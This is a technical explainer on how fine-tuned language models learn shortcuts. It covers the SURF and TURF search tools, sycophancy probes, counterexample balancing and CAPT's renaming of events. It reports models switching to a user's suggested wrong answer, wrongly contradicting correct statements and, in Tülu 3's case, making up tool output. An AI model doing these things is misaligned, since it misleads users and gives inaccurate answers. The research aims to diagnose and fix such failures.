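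The researchers also tested models as released, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of fine-tuning instructions. Because they couldn't tell which patterns each model had seen with which task, they treated an instruction as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words with synonyms. When labelling the mood of tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44.

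Sorting instructions by whether the model got them right can produce such a gap on its own. Suppose half the instructions are clear and lead to right answers 90% of the time, while the other half are confusing and lead to right answers 40% of the time. If swapping in synonyms leaves each instruction as clear as before, the model will score about 75% on the "familiar" group and 47% on the "unfamiliar" one, even if it has learned nothing about grammar. Some of the samples seem very small, since several scores look like sixths or eighths. Only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks.

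The five versions also help distinguish a shortcut from memorisation. A model that has memorised the pair "Paris, France" should give the same answer with every wording and every pattern. The team interprets one Llama 4 Maverick result as memorisation because the model scored 0.84 with familiar patterns and 0.81 with unfamiliar ones on an inference task.

### Why one outside test is not enough

When researchers don't know which cue to change, they often test the model on data from a new source. A good score is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may be using a cue that also works on the new data.

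*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2026) examined whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on up to 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, then tested each model on seven other datasets. A 30-billion-weight model from the older OPT family scored 96.1% on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and 86.0% on a similar one. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, no better than guessing.

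Scores on different tests usually rise together during training because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, the team saved the model at many points in training and fitted a curve f that predicts each OOD score from the in-distribution score. The residual is the part of the score that the curve doesn't explain:

residual at time t = OOD score at time t − f(in-distribution score at time t)

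The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals. Suppose at one point the curves predict 70% on test A and 60% on test B, but the model scores 74% and 57%, so its residuals are +4 and −3. If better-than-expected scores on A usually come with worse-than-expected scores on B, the partial correlation is negative, and choosing the version that does best on A could mean choosing one that does badly on B.

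The sign of this correlation varied from model to model. The correlation between PAWS and the word-overlap test of McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen was +0.84 for SmolLM 3B, +0.60 for OPT 30B and −0.49 for OLMo 2 32B, all fine-tuned on the same dataset. The sign also differed within the OLMo 2 family, where the correlation between PAWS and RTE, a general inference test, was −0.99 for the 7B model and +0.29 for the 32B model. SmolLM, the newest of the three families, had more consistently positive correlations than an OPT model of similar size.

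Some of this variation is probably noise. OPT's accuracy on PAWS stayed close to 50%, so its residuals there may be mostly chance. The study also covered only one kind of task. Its findings are good reason not to assume that a result on one outside test will carry over to another, but weaker evidence that improving on one test makes a model worse on another. If a hospital's model does well at one outside site, that is some evidence that it can handle that site's letterheads and abbreviations, but little evidence that it can handle a third site's.

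### Searching for shortcuts nobody suspects

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called SURF that looks for unwanted behaviour without a particular cue in mind. Its user writes a rubric describing the behaviour, such as telling people they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a list of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". The team had a language model extract these from a public fine-tuning dataset. The search then repeats five steps:

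1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Do this about 360 times.
2. Collect the target model's response to each prompt.
3. Have a judge, another language model, score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric.
4. Keep the prompts with the highest scores from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute a new weight, and use the weights to decide how often to draw it in the next round.

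An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it:

w(a) = Σ score of prompt j, over all kept prompts j that have attribute a

Suppose the kept prompts include two about inventors, with scores of 90 and 80, and one in Russian with a score of 40. "About an inventor" gets a weight of 170 and "in Russian" gets 40, so the next round draws the first attribute about four times as often. A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches settle on different kinds of prompt, so the team typically ran 15 searches at once.

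Researchers applied SURF to leading models of late 2025. SURF returned 75 prompts for each model, and the share that led to an unwarranted contradiction was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because SURF searches for failures. But the failures weren't flukes, since the failure rate usually stayed in the tens of per cent when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many responses.

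In one of the failures, the cue was the single word "Is". Haiku 4.5 said no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never said no to "2+5=7?". The model could clearly do the sum, since in a similar case it rejected 5+8=13 and then gave 5+8=13 as the correction.

Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the instructions its chat products place before a conversation, greatly reduced such failures in Claude models but didn't eliminate them. A clinic should therefore test a model with the same system prompt it will use in practice.

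### Matching a bad response to training examples

Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to find the fine-tuning examples behind a failure. TURF requires access to the training data, so they used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that Ai2 fine-tuned on about 940,000 published examples.

Before the search, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a prompt and a bad response, TURF then works as follows:

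1. A judge describes the response in ten ways without seeing the rubric. Another judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears.
4. It describes the failing prompt in the same way. The description whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

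Hiding the rubric in step 1 matters because a judge that sees it tends to write something like "didn't follow instructions", which only restates the failure.

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. That dataset was presumably meant to teach programming, but its prompts also linked formal English with code.

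Another failure involved LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses used sympy, a software tool for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes made up the tool's output. When the team added LaTeX to problems from another collection without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The model kept this habit even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards only correct answers.

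Tülu 3 also did worse on logic questions after a similar change of format. Its training data included tasks that used headings such as "Context:" and called for a one-word answer. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions in this format, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The change had very little effect on Qwen2-7B, which Ai2 had not fine-tuned. This makes it less likely that the new format simply made the questions harder.

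TURF's counts don't account for how common an attribute is overall. If 80% of all training prompts used formal vocabulary, a count of 831 out of 1,000 would mean little. The figures for "elucidate" and LaTeX are better evidence because they compare one dataset with the rest. TURF also searches only the fine-tuning data and always returns its best match, so it would return a match from that data even if the model had learned the habit in pretraining.

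### Retraining without the suspect examples

Researchers can show that certain examples caused a failure by removing or changing them and training the model again. Murray and colleagues did this with a model that wrongly denied that people had invented things. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge false assumptions. In about 250 of them, the prompt credits an invention to the wrong person, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response denies it. The model learned to deny correct attributions as well, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod when asked when he invented it.

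The team trained models with varying numbers of these denials and of added examples that answer questions about true inventions. Removing denials or adding true inventions made the models reject fewer true facts, and they still rejected more than 90% of the false ones in every case. Removing the rest of the 11,000 examples also lowered the general rate of denial. The failure therefore came from both the 250 denials and the other examples, so checking only the denials would have missed part of the cause.

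The clearest evidence about a shortcut's source comes from a harmless phrase. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and over 100,000 training examples pair this phrase with such problems. When researchers deleted only the phrase from these examples and retrained the model, it never used the phrase. They conclude that the habit doesn't come from pretraining. Deleting the phrase is a cleaner test than deleting the examples, because the model still trains on the same mathematics.

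These methods have several limits. The researchers tested only single prompts and responses, so they could have missed failures that develop over a conversation. They relied on an AI judge, which they told to favour surprising responses. The judge for the contradiction rubric was Claude Opus 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. The retraining experiments changed only the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and didn't repeat the full reinforcement learning that follows. In Tülu 3's published checkpoints, later training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which ones it would strengthen.

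### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a shortcut in a model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that a model may not use everything a probe can read. Researchers therefore have to change the activity as well as read it.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, did both for seven misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. One cue was a user's remark such as "I think the answer is (C)", and others included irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. They used five open model families with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each cue, they collected questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and sorted them into two groups. On "flipped" questions, the model switched to the wrong answer that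 the cue suggested. On "resisted" questions, it kept the right one. They then calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

d = (average activity on flipped questions − average activity on resisted questions) / length of that difference

The further a new question's activity lies along d, the more likely the model should be to follow the cue. On datasets the team hadn't used to calculate d, each chat model's average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. Subtracting d from the activity restored the right answer on 7% to 20% of flipped questions, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. This shows that d affects the answer, but it's probably only part of the mechanism because most of the errors remained.

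The team also tested whether the base models already had these directions. Most base models rarely followed the cues, so there were too few flipped questions for the usual calculation. The researchers instead gave the base model the same questions, grouped by whether the chat model had flipped its answer, and tested whether the base model's activity could separate the two groups. Because the flipped questions might be harder, they repeated the test with the cue removed. In four of the five families, the cue raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The user's direct suggestion raised it the most, by 0.17 on average.

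The models' behaviour showed the same pattern. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave 11 flipped answers and the chat version about 5,950. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because a question can count as flipped only if the model gets it right without the cue, which a base model may do less often. For OLMo 2, the reported flip rate among questions the model could answer was 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after SFT. Training after SFT hardly changed how well the direction worked.

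Qwen 2.5 was the exception, with more flipped answers in the base model (5,580) than in the chat version (about 3,680). This may be because its developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. If so, a bias that one model learns in fine-tuning can pass to a later model through its pretraining data.

All these results come from single-letter answers with no written reasoning. In a small trial with reasoning, the direction seemed much weaker and pointed another way, so the method may not find the same shortcuts in reasoning models.

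Other methods compare the base and fine-tuned models directly. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features from both models' activity on the same text. A feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model may have come from fine-tuning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be too indirect for finding hidden triggers, where the difference between the two models is what matters. It also notes that activation patching, which tests whether parts of a model's activity affect its behaviour, requires researchers to know which behaviour to test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that exaggerates the differences between two models' predictions to make rare unwanted behaviour easier to see. For models adapted with LoRA, researchers can also examine the learned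 change to the weights.

### When a base model shows no bias

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion to Gupta and colleagues. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. To allow for chance, they repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

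Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other if the biases came from the instruction data, while models with the same base should do so if the biases came from pretraining. The team measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when models closely resemble others in their group and near 0 when the grouping explains little. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, so the base model mattered more, but neither grouping explained much. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

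The base models showed very little bias on the three measures that the team reports in detail. On one measure of belief bias, scored from −1 to 1, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base model therefore largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out.

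Both studies can therefore be right, because they make different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, which shows when a bias appears. Itzhak and colleagues compared different base models after the same fine-tuning, which shows whether the result depends on the base. The two studies also examined different biases, and "pretraining" in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment includes every other difference between OLMo and T5, such as size and architecture. But a base model that shows no bias can still be part of the cause. In the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, pretraining likewise supplies a character that appears only after fine-tuning.

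### Telling the sources apart

A team can investigate a shortcut's source by running the same test on four models: the base model, the fine-tuned model, a model trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data, and a model fine-tuned again without the suspect data. In the letterhead example, the last model would train on the same notes with the letterheads removed. The table gives invented flip rates for four possible explanations, after subtracting the changes that occur without any edit.

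| Model | Fine-tuning alone | Pretraining alone | The two add up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained from scratch | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned without letterheads | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one shows how much the model's reliance on the letterhead changed during fine-tuning. The comparison requires a base model that can do the task, because one that answers at random won't respond to the letterhead or to anything else. If the base model doesn't follow instructions well, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "severe" and "not severe", or show it a few worked examples in which the letterhead is unrelated to severity.

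Comparing the fine-tuned model with the one retrained without letterheads shows whether the letterheads were necessary for the shortcut. Everything else about the training should stay the same. Because a smaller dataset can change the result by itself, a team that has to delete whole notes should also train a model with the same number of random notes deleted, as Tu and colleagues did with their counterexamples.

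Removing the letterheads gives a better estimate of what pretraining contributed than balancing them, because training on balanced notes can also correct an association learned in pretraining. Balancing may still be the better remedy.

The model trained from scratch shows whether the fine-tuning data alone is enough to teach the shortcut. It is the only model in the table that distinguishes "fine-tuning alone" from "both are needed". A low flip rate is informative only if this model has learned to do the task reasonably well, which it may not with 1,000 notes. The model also lacks everything else that pretraining provides, including medical knowledge that might have made the letterhead unnecessary, so a high flip rate doesn't prove that the pretrained model learned the shortcut in the same way.

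Very few hospitals or law firms can train a large language model from scratch. They can train a smaller model instead, though it may learn different features. Another option is cross-tuning, which means fine-tuning a second base model on the same notes. If only one of the two models learns the shortcut, the choice of base model matters. If both learn it, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source, but two base models pretrained on similar web text could also share a bias.

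Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds, because a gap of five points between two models means little if repeated runs of the same model differ by as much. Real results will also be less clear than those in the table, and more than one explanation may fit them.

Many organisations adapt a chat model that its developer has already fine-tuned. They can compare versions trained with and without the suspect notes to measure the effect of their own data. If the version trained without the notes still relies on the shortcut, the cause could be pretraining or, as with the Tülu 3 failures, the developer's fine-tuning. To tell which, they need the model from before the developer's fine-tuning, which many companies don't release.

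## Changing the training data: counterexamples, symbols for names, and earlier domain text

A team that suspects that a model has learned a shortcut from its training data can change the data and retrain it. The team can add or emphasise examples that contradict the shortcut, replace the misleading words with neutral symbols, or introduce specialised text earlier in training.

### Adding and balancing counterexamples

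Balancing changes the mix of examples until the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. In the letterhead data, 900 notes fit the shortcut and 100 contradict it. The health service could discard notes until each combination of hospital and severity has 50, but only 200 notes would remain. If it instead kept every note and counted each counterexample nine times, the letterhead would no longer predict severity. But 100 notes would then carry half the total weight, so by a standard statistical formula the set would be equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted notes.

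Collecting new counterexamples avoids this loss, and Wang and Russakovsky found that with photographs it worked better than reweighting. But the service would need 400 more severe cases from Southgate and 400 more routine ones from Northgate. If only one note in ten at each hospital qualifies, someone has to read about 8,000 notes to find them. The data may not need to be perfectly balanced, though. A few hundred counterexamples among hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs helped the models that Tu and colleagues tested, and adding questions about true inventions made Tülu 3 reject fewer true facts.

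Someone has to notice the letterhead before making any of these changes to the data. A method called Just Train Twice tries to avoid that requirement by training an ordinary model, finding the training examples it gets wrong, and training a second model with more weight on those examples. A model that relied only on the letterhead would get exactly the 100 counterexamples wrong, so the second model would train on better-balanced data even if nobody had noticed the letterhead.

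*Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports how well this works on text, using average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst. On online comments labelled for toxicity, ordinary training scored 92.3% on average and 57.1% on the worst group, while training twice scored 91.1% and 69.3%. On natural language inference, training twice raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 72.6% but lowered the average from 82.1% to 78.6%.

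The method also gives more weight to wrongly labelled notes, because the first model tends to get those wrong too. It can't emphasise counterexamples that are missing from the training data, which is a serious limit when the data comes from a single hospital.

### Rewriting examples

If a dataset has no counterexamples, a team can write some. The easiest way is to copy each note, swap the letterhead and keep the label. This turns the 1,000 notes into 2,000, and the letterhead matches the label in exactly half of them. But it only corrects for cues the team has identified. If the hospitals also use different templates, the template will still predict severity.

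Alternatively, the team can rewrite the patient's condition and the label and leave the rest of the note alone. As with the edited photographs of hair, this balances even cues that nobody has noticed, but the writer needs to know enough medicine to change every sign of the illness.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated this kind of rewriting for SNLI, an inference dataset with about 550,000 training pairs. A small model called ELECTRA-Small scored 89.4% on it after training on both sentences of each pair. It still scored 61.6% after training on the second sentence alone, although there are three labels and guessing gives 33.3%. The second sentences evidently contained many giveaways. To find them, Román Jaimes scored every two-word phrase against each label:

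score = log(times the phrase appears with the label) × log(P(label | phrase) / P(label))

"Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in a second sentence that contradicts the first, and scores about 8.2. "In the" is far more common, but only 42% of its uses are in contradictions, so it scores little more than 2.

GPT-5-mini then took examples that contained high-scoring phrases and rewrote the first sentence so that the label changed, leaving the second sentence as it was. For instance, moving two boys' trampoline indoors turned "The boys are outside" into a contradiction. Language models checked each rewrite, and the pipeline kept only those that all of them accepted. Training only on these pairs could have made ELECTRA forget the original task, so each pass through the data mixed 29,262 original and rewritten examples with the same number of fresh random ones.

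The main measure was consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and its rewrite correctly. It rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on the ordinary test fell one point, to 88.4%. The same pipeline produced the 468 test pairs, using phrases from the top of the same kind of list, so the result is weak evidence about cues that the list missed. ELECTRA-Small is also very small by current standards.

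*CoBA* (2025) makes larger changes. It breaks a text into subject-relation-object triples, edits the triples, and has a language model write a new text from them. This is meant to reduce several biases at once, such as gender bias and reliance on particular words.

### CAPT and its causal model

Gui and Ji's method, Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), removes misleading words, whereas rewriting keeps them and changes what they appear with. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, they replace the things and events in a question with random letters, both in fine-tuning and when the model is used. They aim to remove pretraining biases without adding fine-tuning biases.

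The argument starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing directly influences another:

E → X ← S → Y

E stands for the events a question mentions, such as smoking and lung cancer. S is the question's logic, meaning which events affect which and what is being asked. Together they produce the prompt, X. The answer, Y, which includes any reasoning steps, depends only on S, so questions about smoking and ear shape have the same answer if their logic is the same.

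X is a collider, a variable with two causes. Looking only at cases with a certain value of a collider can make its causes correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, gives an example from CLadder, a collection of causal reasoning questions that Gui and Ji also use. Talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution, but talent doesn't affect effort. Among admitted students, the two have a correlation of −0.66, because a less talented student usually needed to work harder to get in.

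Text involves a similar selection. People could write that smoking or ear shape raises the risk of cancer, or that either has no effect, but they mostly write what is true. Of 100 published sentences, 40 might state that smoking raises the risk, 10 that it doesn't, 10 that ear shape raises it and 40 that it doesn't. The word "smoking" would then predict "raises the risk" with 80% accuracy. A model that has trouble following the logic of a question can guess that logic from the events the question mentions.

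Once pretraining is over, Gui and Ji treat the associations inside the model as an unobserved confounder, U, which influences both E and Y. This opens a second route from the prompt to the answer:

X ← E ← U → Y

In their equations, the probability of an answer then contains the terms P(e | u) and P(Y | s, u). An event e is evidence about u, and u affects the answer even when the logic s stays the same. (Their text at one point routes U through S instead, but the equation has it acting on Y.)

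Replacing the events with letters is an intervention on E. Whoever does the replacing now determines E, so P(e | u) becomes P(e) and the arrow from U to E disappears. Fixed letters could still create a new bias in fine-tuning. If K always stood for the cause in questions whose answer is yes, the model could learn to answer yes whenever it saw K. CAPT therefore draws the letters at random for each question, which makes E independent of S given X. What remains is

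P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X), summed over the possible logics s.

This assumes that a language model can pick out the events without being misled by them, that names make no difference to the right answer, and that the unwanted associations enter only through the names.

Gui and Ji's algebra is less informative than it looks, because their formula for the biased pretraining data reduces to the "unbiased" formula even without renaming. The biased formula adds a factor, P(e | X, s), and a sum over events. But for any given prompt and logic, the probabilities of the possible events add up to 1, so the factor drops out. The bias therefore has to be in the model's estimate of P(s | X), which is how it infers the logic from the prompt. A model that did this perfectly would not need the events. Renaming can still help an imperfect model because it removes the misleading words from the prompt.

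### One question through the pipeline

One worked example in the paper concerns a married couple and an alarm clock. The husband affects both the wife and the alarm, and the wife affects the alarm. The alarm rings with a probability of 42% when the husband doesn't set it and 51% when he does. The question is whether his setting it increases the chance that it rings.

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples that people have corrected, lists the events and their two states. "Husband = 1" means that he sets the alarm and "husband = 0" that he doesn't.
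2. It replaces each event with a numbered placeholder throughout the question and the worked solution. A program checks the result and repeats the step until the replacement is consistent.
3. The program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder. With K for the husband, R for the wife and D for the alarm, the question becomes: K affects R and D, and R affects D. If K=0, the probability of D=1 is 42%. If K=1, it is 51%. Does K=1 increase the chance of D=1?
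4. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns through LoRA to produce the answer, with or without the reasoning. Here the reasoning identifies the graph and the type of question, subtracts 0.42 from 0.51 to get 0.09, and concludes "yes".

The finished system uses GPT-4o-mini to rename the events in each new question before giving the question to Qwen. It therefore depends on two models, although the paper's main comparison is between a 3-billion-parameter model and larger ones.

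### How much unfamiliar events hurt

Gui and Ji used CLadder and PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction. A PrOntoQA question might list facts such as "every tabby is a cat" and "mammals are furry", then ask whether Wren, a tabby, is furry. Each test has a familiar set, a swapped set in which the events don't fit common sense, and an invented set with meaningless words. Vamosi explains that CLadder's swapped set changes only one variable per question, producing statements such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". Gui and Ji made the altered PrOntoQA sets themselves.

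The table shows accuracy in per cent for general models without fine-tuning. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | PrOntoQA familiar | PrOntoQA swapped | PrOntoQA invented | CLadder familiar | CLadder swapped | CLadder invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.25 | 54.5 | 44.05 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5 | 61.25 | 78.0 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning | 87.0 | 74.0 | 80.05 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 70.4 |
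| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning and examples | 85.75 | 70.05 | 74.05 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 67.0 | 78.25 | 55.6 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 86.5 | 80.25 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and examples | 86.5 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

GPT-4o's score on PrOntoQA fell from 85% to 67% when familiar events were swapped. Invented words neither help nor mislead the model, so its score on them can serve as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, familiar events seem to have raised the score by about 7 points and swapped events to have lowered it by about 11. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps raised its score on the swapped set to 80.25%, but adding worked examples to the prompt lowered it to 73.5%.

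There was almost no gap on CLadder. GPT-4o's scores of about 56% are weak evidence of this, because a model that is mostly guessing will do equally badly on every set. The scores with reasoning are more convincing because they are well above chance and still hardly differ.

### What CAPT achieved

The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. "Ordinary" means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original questions.

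| Training | PrOntoQA familiar | PrOntoQA swapped | PrOntoQA invented | CLadder familiar | CLadder swapped | CLadder invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, answers only, ordinary | 99.75 | 61.5 | 71.25 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 55.6 |
| 100 examples, answers only, CAPT | 89.0 | 83.75 | 88.75 | 67.2 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| 100 examples, reasoning, ordinary | 99.5 | 70.75 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
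| 100 examples, reasoning, CAPT | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| 200 examples, answers only, ordinary | 100 | 62.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| 200 examples, answers only, CAPT | 92.75 | 86.75 | 90.5 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 62.5 |
| 200 examples, reasoning, ordinary | 100 | 75.0 | 80.25 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| 200 examples, reasoning, CAPT | 95.0 | 88.5 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| 90% of the data, answers only, ordinary | 100 | 58.0 | 77.25 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
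| 90% of the data, answers only, CAPT | 99.25 | 91.5 | 95.5 | 87.6 | 89.4 | 80.8 |
| 90% of the data, reasoning, ordinary | 100 | 74.0 | 83.75 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 88.1 |
| 90% of the data, reasoning, CAPT | 99.5 | 93.0 | 96.75 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, with 100 examples and answers only, CAPT raised accuracy on swapped events from 61.5% to 83.75%. The model with ordinary training answered almost every familiar question correctly, so an in-distribution test would not have revealed its weakness on swapped events. Training the ordinary answers-only model on 90% of the data didn't help with swapped events, where it scored 58%. More examples of the same kind apparently did not reduce its reliance on familiar associations.

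On CLadder, CAPT helped mainly when the model was trained on few examples that included reasoning. With 200 examples that gave only answers, ordinary training did better than CAPT on both altered sets. With most of the data, and with reasoning included, the two methods scored within about two points of each other.

Several of the paper's claims are stronger than these figures support. It reports that CAPT lowers accuracy on familiar events by no more than 3%, which is true with 90% of the data. With 100 examples, however, the PrOntoQA score fell from 99.75% to 89% with answers only and from 99.5% to 87.5% with reasoning. Some of this drop comes from losing a helpful shortcut. But CAPT reached 99% with more data, so the renamed questions are solvable, and the model had not learned to solve all of them from 100 examples.

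According to the abstract, the small model with 100 examples also outperforms larger ones. But on CLadder's invented set it scored 69.4%, while GPT-4o scored 72.4% with reasoning and 74.4% when also given worked examples. Even with 200 examples, CAPT scored slightly below GPT-4o's best result.

Gui and Ji measure bias by the standard deviation of scores across the three sets, where smaller is better. By this measure, GPT-4o without reasoning showed almost no bias on CLadder (0.09), because it was close to guessing on all three sets. With 100 examples and reasoning, CAPT had a larger standard deviation on CLadder than ordinary training (4.47 against 3.33), even though it was more accurate on every set.

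The scores also test the renaming step. If GPT-4o-mini replaced every event correctly, Qwen would see the same kind of lettered question in all three sets and should do equally well on each. With 90% of the data and answers only, Qwen scored 99.25% on familiar events and 91.5% on swapped ones. Most PrOntoQA scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests about 400 questions per set, so this gap is too large to be chance. Either the swapped questions are harder in some other way, or GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes when the events don't make sense. In the second case, part of the bias would have moved into the renaming step.

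Deciding what counts as one event is hard even for people. One of the corrected PrOntoQA examples in the paper has separate placeholders for "real number" and "real", but its renamed question uses the placeholder for "real number" where the original asks about "real". The answer happens to be the same either way.

### Why the letters have to be random

Gui and Ji also tried assigning the letters in alphabetical order. The model improved faster at first but ended up much less accurate than with random letters. They attribute this to a new fine-tuning bias. The bias probably comes from the numbering of the placeholders, which follows the steps of the solution in the paper's PrOntoQA examples. The individual is number 1, its category is number 2, the next category up is number 3, and irrelevant facts tend to have high numbers. A model trained on letters in that order could learn to follow alphabetical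 order instead of working through the argument.

Random letters can still match answers by chance. If a letter fills a certain role in four questions, and half of all answers are yes, the four answers will all be the same one time in eight. Across 26 letters, that produces about three accidental clues. Drawing new letters on every pass through the data would weaken these clues.

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, analysed such accidents mathematically. In one of their examples, strings of two identical symbols have one label and strings of two different symbols have the other, so a model that has learned the rule should label "CC" correctly even if C never appeared in training. They split what a model learns into an ideal classifier, which depends only on the pattern, and an error caused by training examples sharing symbols. The model labels strings of new symbols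 correctly if the ideal classifier's margin, its distance from the wrong answer, is larger than this error. Using more symbols makes overlaps rarer on average, but which examples overlap also matters, so a model can generalise better from one dataset than from another even when both use every symbol equally often.

With 26 letters, two questions with three events each share at least one letter about 32% of the time, and two PrOntoQA questions with a dozen names almost always do. The theory applies to a simplified transformer in which only the last layer learns, so it doesn't give a safe number of letters for a model like Qwen.

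Ordinary letters such as K have one advantage over newly created symbols, because any pretrained model has seen them many times. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that the output weights for tokens a model never sees in training collapse to nearly the same values, so the model has trouble telling these tokens apart. They found signs of this in Gemma 3, which has 99 unused tokens reserved for later use. A team that used those tokens as placeholders could replace a bias with a new source of errors.

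### Shortcuts that remain after renaming

CAPT can only remove shortcuts that depend on names. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found many other shortcuts in CLadder, a test whose questions a program generates by filling in templates. The paper cites CAPT among those that draw strong conclusions from CLadder.

A model can answer questions like the alarm one almost perfectly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Renaming leaves 42%, 51% and "increase" in place, so a model trained on the lettered version can still ignore the causal graph. For questions like the one about talent and effort, the right answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and always "yes" if it asks whether one does not. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision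 trees, scored 86.8% on CLadder using surface features such as these, and 100% on the talent-and-effort type.

Names are a shortcut in CLadder too. In the easier version, the causal effects in a given story always have the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to answer. CAPT hides the story, which probably explains some of its gains. But its CLadder scores can't show that the model learned causal reasoning, since simpler patterns also remain after the renaming.

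Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the original questions, including Qwen2.5-3B, which Gui and Ji used. All four exceeded 80% accuracy with 2,000 examples and 94% with 16,000. They improved at about the same rate, even though the largest had ten times as many weights as the smallest. The team interprets this as a sign that all four learned surface patterns.

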